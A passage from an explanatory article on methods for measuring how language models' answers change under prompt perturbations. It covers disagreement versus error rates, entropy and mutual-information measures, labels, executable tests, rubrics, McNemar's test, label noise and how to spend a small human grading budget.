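Among the pictures that 80 per cent of runs would label "cat", for example, exactly 80 per cent must be cats.

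The proof is short when there are only two classes. Take the pictures that a share q of runs assigns to the first class.

1. Two independent runs disagree if one picks the first class and the other picks the second. This has probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
2. By calibration, a share q of these pictures belongs to the first class, and a run gets each of them wrong with probability 1 − q.
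3. The remaining share 1 − q belongs to the second class, and a run gets each of those wrong with probability q.
4. The error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is the same as the disagreement.

With q = 0.8, both rates are 32 per cent. They are equal for every value of q, so they are also equal over all pictures together. A weaker condition that averages over the classes is enough for this equality. If calibration is imperfect, the two rates differ by at most a measure of the calibration error.

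The theorem also covers two answers drawn at random from the probabilities of one calibrated classifier. For a language model, this would make the noise floor an estimate of the error rate. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and these are also the probabilities that each is correct, its noise floor and error rate are both 34 per cent. But this can't hold at every temperature, because lowering the temperature to 0 removes most of the noise and leaves many of the errors.

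#### Why two wordings are different from two training runs

In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), Kirsch and Gal simplify the proof and show that it relies on the two predictions being independent and having the same distribution, given the input. Predictions from separate training runs with random seeds meet this requirement, but a model's answers to a clean prompt and a misspelled one may not, because the misspelling can change the distribution of answers.

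A tester could avoid that by drawing both wordings at random from one pool of paraphrases. The calibration condition would then apply to the share of wordings that lead to each answer, and any answer the model gives under every wording would have to be right. A language model with a misconception breaks this condition. If it gets 10 per cent of questions wrong, with the same wrong answer to each question under every wording, and always gets the rest right, its error rate is 10 per cent and its disagreement is zero.

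Experiments by Jiang and colleagues suggest the same problem. The two classifiers disagreed slightly more often than they erred (35.4 against 34.1 per cent) when trained on separate sets of pictures, but less often than they erred when trained on the same pictures. Two answers from one language model have even more in common, since the same weights produce both, so disagreement will probably fall further below the error rate.

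The metamorphic tests by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni fit this expectation, although they were not designed to test it. Wrong clean answers were much more common than failed relations, though overly narrow labels account for some of the gap. Disagreement can rise while the error rate falls, as it did when DeepSeek Reasoner reasoned step by step on the logic problems of Zhou, Li and colleagues. A tester who used disagreement to estimate error would have concluded that step-by-step reasoning made the model worse.

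Checking the calibration condition requires labels for the same kind of data, which Kirsch and Gal call circular. Jiang and colleagues list this as a caveat, but think testers can probably assume calibration when new data resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal are less confident, because they find that calibration gets worse as the classifiers disagree more, even on familiar data. The estimate is therefore least reliable when it indicates a problem.

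### Measures that treat all wordings alike

Some measures of sensitivity don't use a clean answer as the reference. Errica and colleagues define one for classification tasks, where a model chooses among C fixed classes. A language model writes rephrasings of the instruction, and the model under test classifies the same input under each of 30 wordings, including the original. Let p(y) be the share of wordings that lead to class y. Then

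sensitivity = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) / ln C

This is the *entropy* of the answers (how spread out they are) divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 if every wording leads to the same class and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all classes.

Suppose there are three classes, and the model picks them 24, 3 and 3 times across the 30 wordings. The mismatch rate would depend on whether the original wording gave the common answer or a rare one, but sensitivity is 0.58 either way. With sensitivity, an unusual clean answer can't dominate the score for a question, and the tester doesn't count the other answers as errors for disagreeing with it.

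Sensitivity doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. As Errica and colleagues point out, a model that assigns every input to the same class gets the best possible sensitivity score, 0. On CommitmentBank, a three-class test of whether one statement follows from another, Llama 3 had a sensitivity of 0.018 with a simple prompt, and Mixtral had 0.017 with a prompt that included examples. They look equally stable, but their F1 scores against the labels were 0.92 and 0.65.

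The measure also can't detect whether a paraphrase has changed the task. It needs fixed classes, so a comparator would first have to group free-text answers. The score depends on the number of classes. With 14 classes, the same 24, 3 and 3 answers would give a sensitivity of 0.24 instead of 0.58.

Sensitivity can help find inputs that need attention. On TREC, where models sort questions by the type of answer they call for, the ten questions with the highest sensitivity for Llama 3 were all about dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?" Errica and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt explaining that dates belong to the class "Number". Across 30 wordings of the instruction, the number of correct answers to these ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. They didn't need labels to find the ambiguity, but they had to know the right class to fix it.

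#### Mutual information and human readers

*The MedPerturb Dataset* uses another symmetric measure, *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one answer helps to predict the other. For a yes/no question it is

MI = Σ P(a, b) ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where a is the answer to the original case, b is the answer to the altered one, and the sum covers the four combinations of yes and no. Higher values are meant to indicate steadier decisions. But the formula measures predictability, not agreement, so a model that reversed every answer would score as high as one that never changed any.

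Mutual information also gives a low score to a model whose answers rarely vary from case to case. A model that recommends managing at home in 2 per cent of cases and never changes an answer scores 0.10, the maximum possible at that rate. A person who recommends it in 40 per cent of cases scores 0.18, and so looks steadier, even though their answer changes in a fifth of all cases.

In the study's main comparison, thirty-six medical students read the same cases as the models. Measured by mutual information, the students' decisions were steadier than the models' when the patient's gender or writing style changed. But the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources, so their scores could not have been high however steady their decisions were. The students may still have been steadier, but mutual information alone can't establish that.

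The researchers do not treat the students' answers as correct, and the students agreed only moderately with one another. No student saw two versions of the same case, so some of the apparent changes in the students' advice are differences between students.

When GPT-4 rewrote the cases as conversations or summaries, the students' recommendations changed more than the models' did. The students recommended managing at home much more often after reading a summary than the original case. The researchers suggest that the rewriting may have hidden or dropped relevant details. If it did, the students could have been right to change their advice, and the models' consistency could have been a mistake.

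## What can serve as the reference instead?

A reference from outside the model under test can be a label, a set of executable tests, a rubric or a human grader's judgement. The tester can then score the clean and perturbed answers separately and tell whether the perturbation made the answer worse or corrected it.

### Task labels

Labels work well for questions with one short correct answer. Once they exist, scoring takes almost no effort, and the same label works for every model and every perturbed version that leaves the correct answer unchanged. But a label covers only the final answer, so a model that reaches it by faulty reasoning still gets full credit.

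Relying on labels also limits which tasks a tester can study. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) at Nvidia built SCORE, the benchmark that repeats each prompt five times. They wanted to avoid subjective judgements, such as those of a judge model, so they used only datasets with verifiable answers, two of multiple-choice questions and one of mathematics problems. They acknowledge that this leaves out tasks such as summarization, where consistency is more subjective.

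### Executable tests for code

Two programs can have different code and still return the same output for every input. A tester who compares their outputs on a set of test inputs can therefore ignore the harmless differences in code that make text comparisons unreliable.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on the 164 Python problems of HumanEval+ under 27 prompt conditions, which combined three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. HumanEval+ has about 764 tests per problem, compared with about 10 in the original HumanEval, so a faulty program is less likely to pass by luck. For GPT-4o mini, one combination of JSON format, expert persona and moderate urgency lowered the pass rate by 12.2 points more than the sum of the three separate effects, which testing one alteration at a time would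 have missed.

A correct program can also fail because of how the tester extracts it from the answer. When models put code inside JSON, they often encode the line breaks twice, and almost every program fails unless the tester corrects this. Jadhav and colleagues recorded how they extracted each program to separate formatting failures from reasoning failures.

Executable tests also work when the correct program changes with the prompt. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson wrote 60 question templates with adjustable values. One asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list between two positions. A program for positions 1 to 8 is wrong for positions 100 to 200, so the answer to one version can't serve as the reference for another. The tests use the same adjustable values as the question. A program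 counts as correct if it is well formed, passes a fixed set of tests and gives the same results as a reference solution on randomly generated inputs.

Honarvar and colleagues ran 100 versions of each template five times and calculated three scores:

- accuracy, the share of all programs that are correct;
- correctness potential, the share of versions that the model solves at least once;
- consistent correctness, the share of versions that it solves every time.

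Suppose a model solves 60 of the 100 versions in all five runs, 30 in three runs and 10 in none. Its accuracy is (300 + 90) / 500 = 78 per cent, its correctness potential is 90 per cent and its consistent correctness is 60 per cent. The 30-point gap between the last two scores is the share of versions that the model solves in some runs but not in others, with the same prompt.

The best of the 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a median accuracy above 95 per cent across the 60 templates, but each did unusually badly on 9 to 14 of them.

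Good tests take a lot of work. When two experienced programmers tried one version of every template, their solutions led Honarvar and colleagues to reword 10 questions and correct 10 sets of tests. And a program that passes every test may still fail on an input nobody thought to include, or be insecure or hard to read.

### Rubrics

A rubric lists what any acceptable answer must contain. For the question "How should I store leftover rice?", it might require the answer to say that the rice should be cooled quickly, kept in the fridge, eaten within a day and reheated until steaming hot. Two answers that cover these points in different words both score 4 out of 4. If the answer to the perturbed prompt leaves out the one-day limit, it scores 3, and the tester can see which point is missing.

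An expert has to write a rubric for each prompt but can reuse it for every model and every perturbed version of that prompt. A person or a judge model then applies the rubric to each answer, and either can make mistakes. A rubric also misses whatever its author left out. An answer could cover all four points and add that rice is safe on the counter overnight, so a good rubric also lists statements that an answer must not contain. The author also has to weight the points, because omitting a safety warning is worse than omitting a minor detail.

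### Blind human grading

Human graders can judge answers when no label, test or rubric exists. The tester shows them the clean prompt and both answers, in random order and without saying which came from the perturbed prompt, and asks whether each answer is acceptable. Graders who knew the source might mark down the answer to the perturbed prompt because they expected it to be worse. The tester can't always hide the source, because an answer may repeat a typo from the prompt, as in "What does 'boyling poit' mean?"

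It is quicker to ask only which answer is better, but a preference doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

Graders can judge tone and usefulness, which a label or a program seldom covers. They are the most expensive option because every new model produces new answers to grade. Graders also don't always agree with each other, as Krumdick and colleagues found with their analysts.

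A tester can check the graders by including some pairs with no real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a null test, comparing two samples from the same model. In a robustness test, the pairs could be two answers to the same clean prompt. Neither answer should do better on average, so these pairs will show whether graders have a bias, such as favouring the answer they read first.

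### Testing harmful changes against repairs

Once the tester has scored both answers, the next step is to check whether the accuracy drop could be due to chance. The usual method is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. It uses only the pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. If the alteration has no overall effect on accuracy, each of these is equally likely to be a harmful change or a repair, like the two sides of a coin. The test statistic is

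(harmful changes − repairs)² / (harmful changes + repairs)

The 10,000-pair example had 700 harmful changes and 500 repairs, so the statistic is 200² / 1,200 = 33.3. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, and a value of 33.3 or more less than once in 100 million tests. The 700 harmful changes are like getting 700 heads in 1,200 coin tosses, which is almost six standard deviations above the expected 600, since the standard deviation is about 17.

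When only a few answers change, the tester should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, where a new method corrects eight wrong answers and spoils one right answer. The chance of nine coin tosses splitting 8–1 or 9–0 in either direction is 20/512, or about 4 per cent.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) apply McNemar's test to models compressed to run more efficiently. They explain that treating the two accuracy figures as independent exaggerates the uncertainty, because both come from the same questions. In the 10,000-pair example, that mistake would give the drop a standard error of 0.62 points instead of the correct 0.35.

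Random variation between runs doesn't bias the test. If a model has the same chance s of answering either prompt correctly, a harmful change and a repair both have probability s(1 − s), so on average they cancel. The tester therefore doesn't need to subtract a noise floor from the accuracy drop, as they would from the mismatch rate. But the variation makes a real drop harder to detect.

Averaging several runs of each prompt reduces that problem. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimates that a difference between two models must be about 11 points to be detectable on HumanEval's 164 problems if the tester ignores the pairing. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over runs lowers it to 2 to 4. The same reasoning applies to two versions of a prompt.

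McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but five paraphrases of the same question are not. Suppose the 10,000 pairs come from 2,000 questions with five paraphrases each, and all five paraphrases of a question always have the same effect. Then there are only 140 independent harmful changes and 100 independent repairs, and the statistic falls from 33.3 to 6.7. *A Calibrated Instrument* avoids this error by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise recommends calculating standard errors from groups of related questions.

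The test is also useful for other yes/no outcomes. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina and colleagues use it to check whether altering a medical case changes how often all the annotators agree. But harmful changes and repairs cancel out in this test too, so a report should give both counts.

### Reporting labels and mismatches together

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, report the accuracy drop alongside the mismatch rate. They tested four small models on 300 labelled items: biomedical research questions, medical exam questions and tweets about vaccines. They altered the prompts either by adding a false health claim, marked as unsupported, or by replacing medical terms with everyday words.

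| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop with false claim | Drop with everyday words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 2.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 12.4 points | 2.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.0% | 6.0 points | 1.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.0% | 8.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Average | 63.4% | 7.2 points | 1.4 points |

With the false claim, Qwen and GPT-4.1 nano both had a mismatch rate of about 19.5 per cent, but GPT-4.1 nano lost 2 points more accuracy. A tester with only the mismatch rates would have thought them equally robust. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 9 to 38 per cent for the mismatch rates, although its text puts Llama's as low as 5 per cent on one dataset.)

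Zhao and Yang conclude that GPT-4.1 nano changed more correct answers, while Qwen switched more often between wrong ones, but the published figures don't prove this. The share of answers that went from correct to wrong could be anywhere from the accuracy drop to half the sum of that drop and the total share of answers that changed. That range is 6 to 12.8 per cent for Qwen and 8 to 13.8 per cent for GPT-4.1 nano, so Qwen may have had more of these harmful changes, offset by more changes from wrong to correct. Reporting separate counts for changes in each direction would have settled the question.

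The published figures are enough for a paired test. GPT-4.1 nano lost a net 24 correct answers out of 300, and about 59 of its answers changed. At most 59 answers can have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so McNemar's statistic is at least 24² / 59 = 9.8. For Qwen, which lost 18, it is at least 5.5. Both drops are statistically significant, even though each model's confidence intervals for clean and perturbed accuracy overlap. The paper says these intervals do not overlap, but in its table that is true only for Mistral.

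#### Accuracy and consistency in SCORE

Nalbandyan and colleagues report each model's average, lowest and highest accuracy across several prompts. They also report a consistency rate, which is the share of all pairs of answers to the same question that match, so no single wording serves as the reference. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had similar consistency rates across prompts (72 and 70.8 per cent), but Llama 3.1 was 6.6 percentage points more accurate. When the researchers repeated one prompt with different random seeds, Qwen2 7B was the most consistent model on both multiple-choice sets, although its accuracy was low.

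One of the ten prompts told the model to reply with a single letter. The researchers left it out of the multiple-choice analysis because it sharply lowered every model's accuracy and they didn't want to exaggerate the models' sensitivity. Such a prompt arguably does more than change the wording, because it prevents the model from working through the problem. But users may write prompts like this, and the reported range excludes them.

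#### Splitting the variance in Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording and how much from some questions being harder than others. They score every answer as right (1) or wrong (0). If pᵢ is the share of wordings of question i that the model answers correctly, then

total variance = variance of pᵢ between questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

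The first term reflects difficulty and the second reflects sensitivity to the prompt. The *brittleness score* is the second term divided by the total.

In the 10,000-pair example, the model is right on both prompts in 68 per cent of pairs, on one in 12 per cent and on neither in 20 per cent. The sensitivity term is 0.12 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03. Accuracy over both prompts is 74 per cent, so the total variance is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192. Dividing the sensitivity term by the total variance gives a brittleness score of about 16 per cent. Harmful changes and repairs both raise the score, while harmless variation doesn't affect it.

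Romanou and colleagues found scores around 50 per cent for most open models and above 25 per cent for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They call the sensitivity term an upper limit because they ran each prompt only once, so the term includes run-to-run noise.

A brittleness score can also be high when few answers change. Suppose a model is right on both prompts in 98 per cent of pairs, with 1 per cent harmful changes and 1 per cent repairs. Its sensitivity term is 0.005 and its total variance is 0.0099, so its brittleness score is about 51 per cent. That is three times the score of the model in the main example, although only a sixth as many of its answers change between right and wrong. Readers need the accuracy and the counts of harmful changes and repairs to interpret the score.

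A more direct result is that a single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 per cent of cases.

### When the labels are wrong

Benchmark labels contain errors too. Suppose 5 per cent of them are wrong, the errors are unrelated to how the model answers, and no answer ever matches a wrong label. Both answers to the affected questions then count as wrong, so any harmful changes and repairs among them disappear from the results:

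measured drop = 0.95H − 0.95R = 0.95 × (H − R)

In the 10,000-pair example, the tester would measure a drop of 1.9 points instead of 2. Measured accuracy would be further off, at about 71 per cent instead of 75.

The error in the measured drop is larger if wrong answers can match wrong labels. When a yes/no question is mislabelled, harmful changes are counted as repairs and vice versa. With 5 per cent of labels wrong, the measured drop is 0.95 × (H − R) − 0.05 × (H − R), or 90 per cent of the true drop. This error is still small compared with that from treating the 33 per cent mismatch rate as a loss of accuracy.

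In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in samples from 15 popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model appeared to get wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed badly written questions to produce what they call *platinum* benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

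Among the 3,062 questions in the 14 text benchmarks, they found 26 with wrong labels and 310 that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, so about 11 per cent had some fault. Questions of the second kind were most common in three reading-comprehension sets, where they made up 16 to 34 per cent of the questions, largely because it was hard to list every valid answer to an open-ended question. These counts are lower limits, since the method misses a faulty question if every model's answer matches the label.

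For most of the benchmarks, label noise accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The rest were real, and on most of the tasks no model got every question right even after the corrections.

Faulty questions can shrink the measured drop, and they can also lead the tester to misclassify a change in the model's answer. One arithmetic problem begins "You had 14 bags with equal number of cookies" and ends by asking how many bags there are. The label is 2, although the correct answer is 14. If a model answers 14 to the clean prompt and 2 to the perturbed one, the tester records a repair when the change was harmful. An ambiguous question can also lead the tester to record a harmful change or a repair when the model switches between two reasonable readings.

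A tester who can't check every label should start with the mismatches. They include all the harmful changes and repairs, as well as pairs in which both answers were marked wrong because the label was wrong. As with the platinum benchmarks, checking the mismatches won't find a wrong label if the model gives the same answer to both prompts.

### How to spend a small labelling budget

Now suppose the 10,000 pairs have no labels, and the tester can afford to have people grade 400 of them. The simplest plan is to choose them at random. Each pair scores 1 for a harmful change, −1 for a repair and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the accuracy drop. The variance of these scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

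variance = H + R − (H − R)² = 0.07 + 0.05 − 0.02² = 0.1196

standard error = √(0.1196 / 400) = 0.017, or 1.7 points

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, so an estimated drop of 2 points would have an interval from about −1.4 to 5.4. Because that interval includes zero, the tester couldn't tell whether the alterations had made the model worse.

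The alternative is to grade 400 of the 3,300 mismatches. Among these, 700 / 3,300 = 21.2 per cent are harmful changes and 500 / 3,300 = 15.2 per cent are repairs, a difference of 6.1 points. Hence

variance = 0.212 + 0.152 − 0.061² = 0.36

standard error among mismatches = √(0.36 / 400) = 0.030

Mismatches make up 33 per cent of all pairs, so the tester multiplies both the difference and its standard error by 0.33. The estimated drop is again 2 points, but the standard error is now 0.33 × 0.030 = 0.0099, or about 1.0 point. The tester would have to grade about 1,220 random pairs to get the same precision.

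The saving arises because matching answers contribute nothing to the accuracy drop if the comparator is right. Kübler and colleagues similarly recommend leaving out questions on which two models' scores are unlikely to differ. They cut MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the questions that revealed a difference.

The advantage is smaller if most of the work is reading the answers. A grader has to judge two answers in a mismatch but only one in a true match. With 800 judgements, the tester could grade 400 mismatches or about 600 random pairs, and the random pairs would give a standard error of 1.4 points.

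#### Why the tester should also grade some matches

Grading only mismatches assumes that no match hides a change in correctness. That assumption fails if the comparator misses a real difference, or if the alteration changed the task and the model repeated an answer that no longer fits. Suppose 134 of the 6,700 matches (2 per cent) are harmful changes. The true drop is then 3.3 points, but the tester would still estimate about 2 points, no matter how many mismatches people graded.

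A random sample of matches tests the assumption. If none of 100 graded matches hides a change, the true share could still be about 3 per cent, enough to shift the accuracy drop by 2 points. With 300 clean results, the possible shift is about 0.7 points. If some matches do hide changes, the tester can estimate their contribution and add it:

accuracy drop = 0.33 × (average score among mismatches) + 0.67 × (average score among matches)

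A tester also needs to grade matches to estimate accuracy. In the example, the clean answer is right in 58 per cent of mismatches and 84 per cent of matches. A tester who graded only mismatches and treated them as representative would put clean accuracy at 58 per cent instead of 75. The table shows the results of different ways of allocating 400 grades, assuming that no matched pair contains an undetected change.

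| Pairs graded | Standard error of the accuracy drop | Standard error of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 random pairs | 1.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 400 mismatches | 1.0 point | no valid estimate |
| 300 mismatches, 100 matches | 1.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 200 mismatches, 200 matches | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |

#### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of choosing which pairs people grade, a tester can have a program predict every grade and use a few human grades to correct the predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for this. For an average, it is

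estimate = average prediction over all N cases − average error of the predictions on n labelled cases

The formula comes from survey sampling, where it is called the difference estimator. The standard error is

√(variance of the errors / n + variance of the predictions / N)

When N is much larger than n, precision depends mainly on how much the prediction errors vary. The confidence interval is valid even if the predictions are poor, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of the same population. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) checked this independently and found that the method's error rates held, while those of an earlier correction method held only under very strong assumptions.

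In the 10,000-pair example, a judge model could grade both answers in every pair, and people could grade 400 randomly chosen pairs. If 3 per cent of the judge's scores for pairs (1, 0 or −1) are off by one, equally often in each direction, the standard error is about √(0.03 / 400 + 0.12 / 10,000) = 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points. That is slightly better than grading 400 mismatches. If 12 per cent of the scores are off by one, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, and the tester would do slightly better to ignore the judge.

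The comparator's verdict can't replace the judge here, because a mismatch doesn't show whether the answer got better or worse. Using the verdict as the prediction would lower the standard error only from 1.73 to 1.72 points. The verdict is much more useful for deciding which pairs people should grade.

The two approaches can be combined, but if people grade mismatches more often than matches, the graded pairs are not a random sample and the basic formula no longer applies. The tester then has to apply the formula to matches and mismatches separately and weight the two results by group size. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) cites newer methods that use both predictions and active selection of cases, including *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*.
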